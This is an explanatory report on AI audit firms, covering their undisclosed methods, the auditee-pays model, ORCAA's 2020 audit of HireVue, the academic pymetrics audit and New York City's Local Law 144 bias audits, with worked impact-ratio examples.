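# AI audit firms: why their methods stay secret, who pays them, and what outsiders can check

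## What AI audit firms do and what an audit method consists of

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a model that prices insurance, a social network's feed or a general-purpose chatbot. The company being audited is called the auditee. Depending on the system, auditors may look for discrimination against a group of people, leaks of personal data, dangerous output or weak security.

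Audits of this kind predate the firms that now sell them. Social scientists had long run audit studies, such as sending employers matched applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent race, and in 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar methods for finding discrimination on online platforms. Journalists and academics then made the subject widely known with their own audits. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. ProPublica needed no contract with the score's maker, and it published its data and method.

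A commercial auditor works under a contract with the organization it audits. The contract gives the auditor access to the system and often controls what happens to the report. Most of these firms publish little about how they test and grade, so outsiders have to take their conclusions largely on trust. Eticas, an audit firm in Barcelona, has itself written that most practitioners' methods are unpublished.

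### The firms and their customers

The small specialist firms mainly audit for bias. ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing) is the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's American firm. BABL AI, in Iowa, audits hiring software and other systems and also trains auditors. Holistic AI, in London, sells software for tracking and testing a company's AI systems, and also does audits. Eticas audits for bias and wider social harm. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Auditing* directory lists an open-source Python library from Eticas, dated 2025, that calculates fairness metrics.

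The four largest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) came to AI from financial auditing and already have the clients. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, by ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, describes the market as a considerable opportunity for accountants. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditors' routines, standards bodies and venture capital will shape what auditing means in practice as legal duties become commercial projects.

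A separate group of organisations evaluates frontier models, meaning general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private ones, and the UK AI Security Institute among the government bodies. Each tends to specialise. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio on biological risks. The evaluators work with a handful of developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, and usually test what a model can do or tends to do. They rarely review the company as a whole. The non-profits and government institutes that do this work probably employ only a few hundred people full-time.

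*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed auditors who had examined systems in technology and social media, hiring, consumer goods, insurance and credit, and state and local government. Much of the work comes from clients who fear bad publicity. O'Neil told the researchers that audits need leverage from regulators, lawsuits or reputational risk, and that "right now, we only have reputational risk. Sometimes." Laws have since added some demand, but it may not last. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in July 2025 that a political turn towards deregulation would probably remove compliance as a motive.

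The British government has estimated the size of the country's market for "AI assurance", a wider category that includes advice, training and software as well as audits. According to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 524 firms supplied such services and generated about £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what they produced minus the cost of what they bought in). Only 84 specialised in assurance, and they accounted for about £0.36 billion of the total. An earlier government study had found 17 such specialists in 2023. The rest of the 524 were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had built the capacity for their own use.

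No comparable British figure exists for audits alone, so £1.01 billion is best read as an upper limit on that year's audit market. The forecasts are even less certain. DSIT expected the AI assurance market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the potential at £18.8 billion, assuming that barriers to AI adoption fall away. The roadmap also described the quality of what these firms sell as "currently unclear".

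### First-, second- and third-party audits

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. In the distinction that Costanza-Chock and colleagues take from *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022), a company's own staff conduct a first-party audit, a contractor conducts a second-party audit, and researchers or organisations with no contractual relationship to the company conduct a third-party audit. Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm, which the company abandoned after the review found discrimination against women, was a first-party audit. ProPublica's analysis of the reoffending score was a third-party audit.

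Sources disagree on whether commercial auditors are second-party or third-party. By the definition above, ORCAA is a second-party auditor whenever a client hires it, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts both the big accounting firms and the audit specialists in the second-party group. The British government calls outside assurance firms "third-party" providers even though their clients pay them, and Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for any auditor independent of the developer, whether or not the two have a contract.

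A dispute over the American company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, shows that a study with a fully published method may still not be accepted as a third-party audit. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two academics working as contractors, examined the company's code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. They published the full method and results at a peer-reviewed conference, which is more than most auditors do. But when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit, many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

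Auditors' independence is in doubt because the audited company usually chooses and pays them, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. Raji and colleagues cite clear precedents in other industries of auditors being compromised because the companies they audited selected, paid or employed them. Auditors who work without a contract, however, can lack access to what they need to examine. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 50% of third-party (independent) auditors lacked access to data or technical parts of the system, as did 58% of second-party (contracted) auditors and no first-party (in-house) auditors. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, while in-house and contracted auditors often could not. These percentages come from very small groups, at most 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so only the broad pattern is worth considering.

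A journalist interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside the company. The journalist called inside access a possible "trap" because the company decides what the visitor sees.

### The layers of an audit method

An auditor makes a series of choices to get from a general worry ("this chatbot might leak personal data") to a verdict ("low risk"). These choices fall into five layers. The figures in the table are invented.

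| Layer | What the auditor decides | Example: a customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk vocabulary | Which risks to look for, and what each name covers | "Privacy leakage": the model reveals one customer's data to another |
| Test | How to provoke or detect the problem, and with what data | 1,000 scripted attempts to extract planted customer records |
| Metric | Which number to take from the test | The share of attempts that succeed: 4 in 1,000, or 0.4% |
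| Threshold | The value at which the verdict changes | Fail above 0.1% |
| Grading rule | How several results combine into one verdict | One failed test fails the whole system |

A change in any one layer can reverse the outcome. The same chatbot would pass if the threshold were 1%. Cleverer extraction attempts might raise the 0.4% to 5%. If the grading rule averages the privacy score with good scores for accuracy and bias, the system may pass overall despite the leak. A client or member of the public who reads only that the auditor "assessed privacy" learns the name of the risk but not how thoroughly the auditor tested for it.

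Operational detail means the tests, their data, the metrics, the thresholds and the grading rule that a second competent auditor would need to repeat the audit. The risk vocabulary alone is not enough, and a firm loses little by disclosing it, since lists of AI risks are common. The requirement is hard to meet for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that many evaluations rely on proprietary prompts, specialised human expertise or particular software settings that nobody fully documents, and that even a change in model version can alter the result. They also find that the criteria for passing or failing are "often implicit rather than codified". In such cases the firm may have no written threshold to hide, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a threshold kept secret.

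The layers are harder to apply when the auditor reviews an organisation. ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, relied on documents and on interviews with people inside and outside the company. In an audit like this, the test is a set of questions put to chosen people, and the metric may be only a rating of high, medium or low. A second auditor would still need to know whom the first one asked, what the questions were and what separates a medium rating from a high one.

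More is public about metrics than about any other part of an audit method. Free software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 calculates many fairness metrics on a client's data, but somebody has to pick one. Reid Blackman, head of the consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system cannot be fair on all metrics at once, so the choice among them is an ethical decision that depends on the use. The British Standards Institution, which sells a testing service for algorithms and datasets, measures bias according to the international standard ISO/IEC 24027. A buyer can therefore look up the measurement techniques, but someone must decide separately how much bias is too much.

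### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Hiring has an unusually simple metric with an unusually well-known threshold. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose that 70% of women and 75% of men pass an automated screening test. The impact ratio for women is

0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93

The four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, sets the threshold at 0.8. Agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a procedure has an adverse impact on the group, though not as proof of unlawful discrimination. The test's ratio of 0.93 is above the threshold, but would fall below it if fewer than 60% of women passed.

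Although the metric and threshold are both public here, the auditor still has choices to make, and the choice of which groups to compare can change the result. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 80 white men, 75 white women, 75 Black men and 60 Black women pass. Women pass at 67.5% and men at 77.5%, a ratio of 0.87. Black applicants also pass at 67.5% and white applicants at 77.5%, which gives the same ratio. Both ratios are above the 0.8 threshold. But comparing Black women with white men gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, which is below it.

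An audit that combines sex and race in this way is called intersectional. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 65% of auditors said they did such analyses, but the researchers could not check this because very few auditors shared examples of their methods or results. Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of pymetrics, said that for very small groups "sample size issues are very real". In a group of ten applicants, for example, one extra rejection lowers the selection rate by ten percentage points. An auditor therefore needs a rule for when a group is too small to report, and this rule is also part of the operational detail.

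### Two surveys of the field

For a survey published in June 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in AI auditing. They interviewed leading figures and received 152 answers to an anonymous questionnaire, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Only 7% of these auditors, or three or four people, used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own frameworks and tools, often for a particular use, and 38% used none of the ready-made audit tools on the researchers' list.

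The researchers also asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to any documentation and four linked to results. This is better evidence than an opinion poll because it records what auditors did, although some may have skipped the question because they were in a hurry. Several respondents gave client confidentiality as their reason for not sharing a link. Yet 82% agreed in principle that results, or at least some documentation, should be public. Among all respondents, 42% wanted the law to require disclosure of the full code, method and outcomes, while 39% wanted it to require only the key metrics.

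Respondents who named the best auditors in the field tended to name people who publish, and O'Neil came first with nine mentions. Costanza-Chock and colleagues conclude that publishing does not seem to reduce trust in an auditor. That may hold only among their respondents, many of whom were researchers and advocates. A corporate client could well value discretion more than publication.

Asked about regulation of AI audits, 75% of respondents called it absent or barely present, 24% wanted it stronger and 1% found it sufficient. The question did not cover technical standards, but interviewees were just as critical of those. An internal audit lead at a social media company said that "there are literally no standards".

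Ojewale and colleagues studied the tools that AI auditors use. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations in North America and Europe, and between August 2022 and September 2023 they collected software, checklists, guides and other resources for auditors. The first version of their study, from 2024, catalogued 390 tools, and the latest catalogues 435. In the first version, 184 tools helped auditors set or manage standards, 116 measured a system's performance, and two helped auditors communicate results.

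About 78% of the tools were free and open-source, partly because the researchers searched for public ones. This is compatible with only four of 43 auditors linking to results, because the tools supply only some layers of an audit method. Performance tools supply metrics and some tests. The tools for standards were largely statements of principle and checklists, and only 8% of them included any code or data. Thresholds and grading rules have to come from elsewhere, and the practitioners noticed their absence. One, from a civil society group, asked of the new audit laws, "What are we auditing for?" and said that the right metrics remained unclear even with a legal benchmark in mind.

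The field has changed since both studies were done. The 2022 survey predates ChatGPT, so its respondents were thinking mostly of hiring tools, risk scores and face recognition. New York City has since begun to enforce a law that requires employers to publish summaries of bias audits. In December 2025, evaluators of frontier models, including METR and SecureBio, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, now covers who may audit and certify a company's system for managing AI. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the standard governs the auditor's impartiality but not the evidence behind an audit.

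The British government has convened a consortium, led by the computing institute BCS, to build an AI assurance profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks for the first year, including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need from their clients. The list does not cover what auditors should disclose about their own methods.

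## The 2020 audit of HireVue by ORCAA

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software for recording and assessing job interviews. Candidates answer set questions in front of a webcam, and some also play short games that measure mental abilities. The employer can have people watch the recordings or let HireVue's algorithms score them. About 20% of HireVue's customers used the automated scoring in January 2021, according to *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021).

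For years some of the algorithms also analysed candidates' faces. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. EPIC's *In re HireVue* sets out the charges, including that the algorithms were secret, that candidates could not see their scores, and that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition.

ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, audited one HireVue product in April and May 2020. ORCAA's eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), is dated 15 December, and HireVue released it four weeks later. Few such reports become public because nondisclosure agreements cover almost all of them, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

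### The four steps of the audit

ORCAA examined pre-built assessments that employers used for early-career applicants, including students. The algorithms used each candidate's recorded answers and game results to score eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. These scores determined the candidate's rank. The top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

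ORCAA described its audit as an "extended conversation" in four steps. In the first step, preparation, ORCAA defined the use case and read background documents from HireVue.

ORCAA then interviewed stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in the algorithm, about how it could fail and what that would mean for them. Within HireVue, it spoke to the data science, psychology, legal and product teams. Outside the company, it spoke to Integrate Advisors, which represented neuro-atypical candidates; Jopwell and re:work, which represented minority candidates; one HireVue client; and one AI fairness researcher. Integrate Advisors had already helped HireVue before the audit by checking interview questions for confusing wording. ORCAA's list includes no individual job candidates, although HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had interviewed some.

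In the third step ORCAA entered the stakeholders and their concerns in a grid that it calls the Ethical Matrix. ORCAA and HireVue then discussed the grid together to decide which concerns were most pressing. They looked for concerns that would threaten the whole algorithm if they came true, or would be a "dealbreaker" for one of the stakeholders. Four came out on top:

- The scores might be biased against a demographic group.
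- The assessment might not work for everyone, such as people with speech disorders or little experience of technology.
- Some groups might be more likely to opt out.
- Candidates might not understand what the assessment was looking for.

ORCAA did not publish the completed grid or explain how it weighed one concern against another, so readers cannot tell who raised which concern, which ones ORCAA and HireVue set aside, or whether the two disagreed. According to a footnote, a fuller description of the process is "available upon request".

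The last step was a remediation plan, a set of task lists for what HireVue would do about each concern. Of the 20 entries, six describe work that HireVue had finished or begun before the audit, four describe work finished since, and ten describe work in progress or planned. The main safeguards against biased scores (testing for group differences, removing variables that stand in for race or gender, and balancing the training data) predate the audit.

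### HireVue's tests for adverse impact

The report is most precise about HireVue's own tests. HireVue compares pass rates by gender, age, race and ethnicity, and asks two questions about any gap.

One of HireVue's tests is whether the gap between groups is large enough to matter in practice. The main metric is the impact ratio, with the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. HireVue finds no evidence of adverse impact if the ratio is above 0.8 and the sample contains at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It treats the result as inconclusive if the ratio is below 0.8 in a small sample, or if the ratio is only slightly below 0.8 and two other measures of the gap fall within set ranges (0.7 to 1.4 for the odds ratio and −0.2 to 0.2 for Cohen's h). It counts any other result as evidence of adverse impact.

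HireVue also checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It uses a z-test, a standard test for the difference between two proportions, at a significance level of 5%.

If both tests indicate adverse impact, HireVue does not release the assessment. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue recommends that clients not use the assessment to disqualify candidates, and it monitors the problem, tries to reduce it or collects more data. Suppose that 60% of men and 45% of women pass, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 men and 200 women, the gap is also statistically significant, so HireVue would hold the assessment back. With 40 of each, the gap could easily be due to chance, so HireVue would release the assessment with that recommendation. ORCAA does not report how often HireVue has made the recommendation, or whether clients follow it.

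These passages give a metric, thresholds and a grading rule, which is more than most audit reports offer, but they omit details needed to repeat the tests. They don't define "slightly" below 0.8. A ratio above 0.8 in a small sample fits neither of the first two categories, so read literally, the rule would count it as evidence of adverse impact, which HireVue almost certainly did not intend. HireVue also drops variables that are "highly correlated" with race, gender or age and "not very predictive" of the job-related outcome, but the passages give no cutoff for either. Presumably, a highly correlated variable can stay if it is also highly predictive.

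The metric, thresholds and grading rule are all HireVue's. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but did not say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. It published no pass rates, impact ratios, sample sizes or score gaps. It also considered whether the algorithms accurately predict the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and wrote only that "they do". The audit did not address whether high scorers go on to do the job well.

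### Short answers and human review

The audit prompted an analysis that found ethnic differences in how often HireVue's software sends videos to human reviewers. The software checks whether each video contains enough speech to score, and sends the roughly 5% that don't to a reviewer. HireVue had introduced this check to protect groups that might suffer if an algorithm scored answers with little content. Minority candidates' videos went to human review more often, and a key reason was that these candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know".

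HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers for the algorithm to score them accurately, and stopped sending them to people. ORCAA said this closed the gap. HireVue was also considering asking a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more?"

The audit led to a change in the product. But ORCAA gave no rates for any group before or after the change, and equal rates of human review do not guarantee equal treatment, because an algorithm may judge "I don't know" more or less harshly than a person would. ORCAA recognised the same problem elsewhere in the report, noting that candidates with head or face coverings might be sent to human review more often and that nobody knew whether this would help or hurt them. It did not discuss how the new scoring would affect candidates who gave short answers.

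### What HireVue told the public

ORCAA wrote that its work was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. It said it had not covered custom assessments, which HireVue builds for one client and which may predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews. HireVue chose the use case, and ORCAA encouraged it to pick a "challenging" one because hard cases are more informative. The case was therefore "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA also said it relied on HireVue's word about which remediation steps were complete and about data security, which is outside ORCAA's expertise.

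HireVue announced the results in a press release on 12 January 2021 (HireVue, 2021). The release quoted ORCAA's favourable conclusion about "The assessments", meaning the pre-built ones ORCAA had examined, but replaced "The" with the company's name in brackets. This made the sentence seem to cover HireVue's assessments in general. The next sentence said that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case". Zuloaga (2021) called the assessment both "representative" and "challenging" in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog. Neither text mentioned that the audit had left out custom assessments or that ORCAA had not verified the remediation.

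HireVue announced the end of facial analysis alongside the audit, which made it easy to connect the two. HireVue described the decision as separate from the audit, and ORCAA supported this in its report, writing that the phase-out had begun before the audit. HireVue had stopped building visual features into new models and was removing them from older ones at each model's annual review. Some older models could therefore still have been using facial data when HireVue made its announcement.

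HireVue's explanations for the decision varied in emphasis. In its press release, the company called the decision proactive and said that advances in language analysis had left visual data with little to add. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. In 2019, a HireVue executive had said that 10% to 30% of a candidate's score could depend on facial analysis, a much larger figure, though for a different quantity. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal review, which found that the benefit did not justify "the concern it was causing".

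### Access to the report, criticism and replies

HireVue controlled access to the report as well as the announcement. ORCAA did not post the report. In *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, a notice on ORCAA's website, its chief strategist, Appel (2021), sent readers to HireVue, where anyone could download the report after accepting a legal agreement. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had to promise not to share it in any way. His article *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Engler, 2021) therefore criticised HireVue's account of the audit without quoting the passages that contradicted it.

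Engler mainly accused HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that the audit had cleared all its assessments. The audit had not examined the most criticized products, which used facial analysis or predicted job performance. Engler concluded that HireVue seemed more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection", though he accepted that the audit might have helped the company improve. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning it into marketing. Bloomberg Government's later report, *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*, described the accusation as one of "audit-washing".

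HireVue rejected the criticism. Parker told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the results. HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available and its press release had specified that the audit covered one scenario. The release did specify this, but HireVue also used the word "representative", which ORCAA had expressly declined to use.

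It is unclear who made the audit so narrow, because the public record contains HireVue's account of how the two sides agreed on the scope but no comparable account from ORCAA. ORCAA did not look at HireVue's code or training data. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access, that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, and that its approach was to study how the algorithm affects stakeholders. Engler wrote that ORCAA had clearly proposed broader examinations, but the report contains no such proposal. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

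Jacob Appel gave ORCAA's only substantial reply, telling VentureBeat that complaints about the release of the results should be considered alongside the lack of legal standards. He proposed that the law require companies to disclose audit reports, as it requires listed companies to disclose financial statements. Such a law would have removed the download agreement but not the misleading press release. Some auditors try to protect themselves by contract or by refusing work. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, said she had turned down audits when the companies being audited demanded to review them before publication.

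### The audit of pymetrics

The academic audit of pymetrics, a few months after ORCAA's, shows how much more a willing company can let outsiders see. Pymetrics had job candidates play twelve games and compared their results with those of a client's best employees. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues tested the company's claim that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule.

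The auditors received the source code, the records of seven completed client projects and, for one of them, the full data. Pymetrics chose five of the seven projects at random from the previous six months. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned. In one test, they acted as a client who wanted a biased model and supplied made-up data in which, for example, white men were overrepresented among the best employees. The software either produced a model that met the four-fifths rule or produced no model. The auditors also found that the software allowed employees to release a model without testing it. They judged the risk acceptable because pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

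Another test, like ORCAA's finding on short answers, concerns a detail of data handling that affects some groups more than others. When a candidate skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues found in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that Black players had more gaps than others, and that groups played differently, so the median might misrepresent them. They took 8,120 players with complete data, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and compared seven ways of filling them in. The company's method was the least accurate. They then retested one client's model with data from each method. The model satisfied the four-fifths rule in every case at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, and pymetrics normally set its cut-offs at the 50th and 70th. The auditors published their method, sample size and charts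 of the impact ratios, so readers can see why they considered the flaw harmless, whereas ORCAA's readers have to take the equivalent conclusion on trust.

The pymetrics auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio or the company's choice of groups, and not to examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not test whether the games predict job performance. Code, data and internal manuals remained confidential, so another team could not repeat the work without the company's help. At pymetrics' request, the auditors removed the section on model training from the public version of their report and referred readers to a less detailed account in the conference paper.

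The two publications also differ in how they present one result. The auditors wrote the report alone, while four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. According to the paper, no model built with another way of filling gaps outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". The report, however, identifies one alternative as the fairest model overall, though it found fewer of the strong performers (68% against the original's 75%), and another as possibly the best choice, with similar fairness and slightly better detection (77%). The paper leaves out these figures "for brevity". It also states that pymetrics did not alter the methods or results, and the difference may be no more than careless condensing, but readers can discover it only from the separate report.

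They can do so because the auditors had secured the right to publish. Northeastern University posts the report on its *Algorithm Audits* page, along with the contract, the budget, the work plan and an agreement that barred the lead auditor from working for competitors. ORCAA's report discloses neither its fee nor its contract terms. Under Northeastern's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments, none of which depended on the findings. The auditors say they received all the money before they delivered their results. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft, ask for trade secrets to be removed and add an explanation of how it was fixing any problems. It could not edit the report or otherwise limit its publication.

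Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the pymetrics audit much more thorough and transparent than ORCAA's audit of HireVue, and suggested that under clear standards ORCAA's work might count only as a "case study or review". It also noted that the academics who audited pymetrics had other means of support, while ORCAA depended on clients. Two audits are too few to show that funding caused the difference. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, was harsher on both, saying in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that, without common standards, such reports are not audits but "a consulting gig".

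The pymetrics contract allowed the company to use the university's name in an initial press release and to share that release through its marketing channels. It also required both sides to describe their relationship "accurately and appropriately", but there was still a dispute over calling the study a third-party audit.

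## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics commissioned their audits voluntarily. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required many employers to get a yearly "bias audit" of the software they use to choose among job applicants, and to post the results. The law also specifies the metric, so that part of the audit method is public and the same for everyone. The data behind the metric and many choices about how to apply it are still private.

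*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's law on hiring software as the first in the world to mandate bias audits for commercial products. Councilwoman Laurie Cumbo sponsored it in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, went through two drafts of the detailed rules and two delays before adopting a final version in April 2023. Supporters expected published results to help applicants avoid biased tools and to push employers and vendors towards fairer ones.

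### What the law requires

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The vendor that built the tool has none of these duties, partly because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

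The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, but only if this output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If two companies rank applicants with identical software, one that gives the ranking more weight than the interview needs an audit, but one that gives the two equal weight does not. Each company decides for itself which case applies to it.

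Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If the tool only scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can differ greatly from how employers use the scores. A company that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would still report the share of each group that scored in the top half.

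Auditors must calculate the impact ratio for men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two. The posted summary must give each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. It must also explain the source of the data and state how many applicants were left out because their sex or race was unknown. ORCAA's report on HireVue, the best-known voluntary audit, contained no pass rates or ratios, so the law produces much more information on this point.

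Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In an example DCWP invented for its rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could post that result and keep using the tool. DCWP confirms in its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law does not require employers to act on any result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

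### What the auditor and the client decide

The rule calls for auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's results for real applicants. The data may come from several employers, who need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. An employer can rely on an audit of this pooled data if it has contributed any of its own records or has never used the tool. The data may also cover only one region or period, in which case DCWP asks for an explanation in the audit.

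An auditor who finds too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

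An invented example shows how much the choice of data can matter. Two employers use the same tool, and an auditor pools their records.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, against women |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.67, against men |
| Pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.86, against women |

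Each employer's ratio is well below four-fifths, but the pooled ratio is 0.86 because the gaps at the two companies run in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Both employers may post the pooled ratio. Every figure in the pooled row is correct, but a woman applying to employer A would not see the 0.60 ratio there and could not calculate it without the separate counts.

### A pooled audit of a HireVue tool

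DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024) is one such summary. DCI, a human resources consultancy in Washington, analysed a HireVue assessment that rates the "adaptability" of applicants for internships and graduate jobs and puts them in a top, middle or bottom tier. The data cover applicants across the country between 2022 and 2024. DCI wrote that the data came from multiple employers but did not name them or say how many there were.

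DCI did not simply add up the raw counts, as DCWP's own example does. It argued that jobs and applicant pools differ too much between employers for that. Instead, it calculated results separately for each use of the tool, then averaged the selection rates. It also averaged the impact ratios, using logarithms (it took the logarithm of each ratio, averaged the logarithms and converted the result back). In the invented example, women's selection rate is 0.60 times men's at employer A and 1.50 times men's at employer B, so DCI's method would give

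√(0.60 × 1.50) = 0.95

The same records therefore yield 0.86 or 0.95, depending on how the auditor combines them. DCI is right to object to adding raw counts, which can create gaps as well as hide them. But averaging also lets opposite gaps cancel, and in this case it hides even more than adding the counts does.

Some of the posted results are unfavourable. The ratio for reaching the top tier was 0.79 for Asian applicants, 0.77 for applicants of two or more races, and 0.74 for Asian men compared with white women. HireVue's customers would have had little reason to publish such figures without the law.

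Other figures are hard to interpret. Half of the 16 men of two or more races reached at least the middle tier, compared with 79% of white women, the reference group. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.63, but DCI reports an impact ratio of 1.67, which appears to favour these men strongly. DCI's ratio could still be correct. If all 16 men had applied to an employer where only 30% of white women reached that tier, the ratio there would be 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67. DCI warns that the combined ratios cannot be calculated from the rates in the tables. Without figures for each employer, readers cannot check those ratios.

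Choosing a reference group is also more complicated than the law's definition suggests. When DCI compared how often each racial group reached at least the middle tier, it used Asian applicants as the reference group, although their 81% rate was slightly lower than the rates for Black, white and Hispanic applicants. DCI explained that it considers both a group's selection rate and how well the data cover that group across employers. It also said that several of the city's requirements do not match current professional practice, and that it followed them only to comply with the law.

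Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found signs that several employers had posted the same results. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to draw on the same analyses. DCI had conducted all the audits that appeared to be duplicated. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which is lawful, but it means that an applicant to Burlington may be reading figures based on little or no data from Burlington.

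### Excluded groups, missing data and test data

The pymetrics games, which the academic audit examined in 2020, now have a yearly audit under the city's law. Harver, which sells them, ran the tests itself in 2025. BABL AI then interviewed staff, inspected documents and samples of the data, observed some of the procedures and gave a verdict of "pass". pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, includes BABL AI's report.

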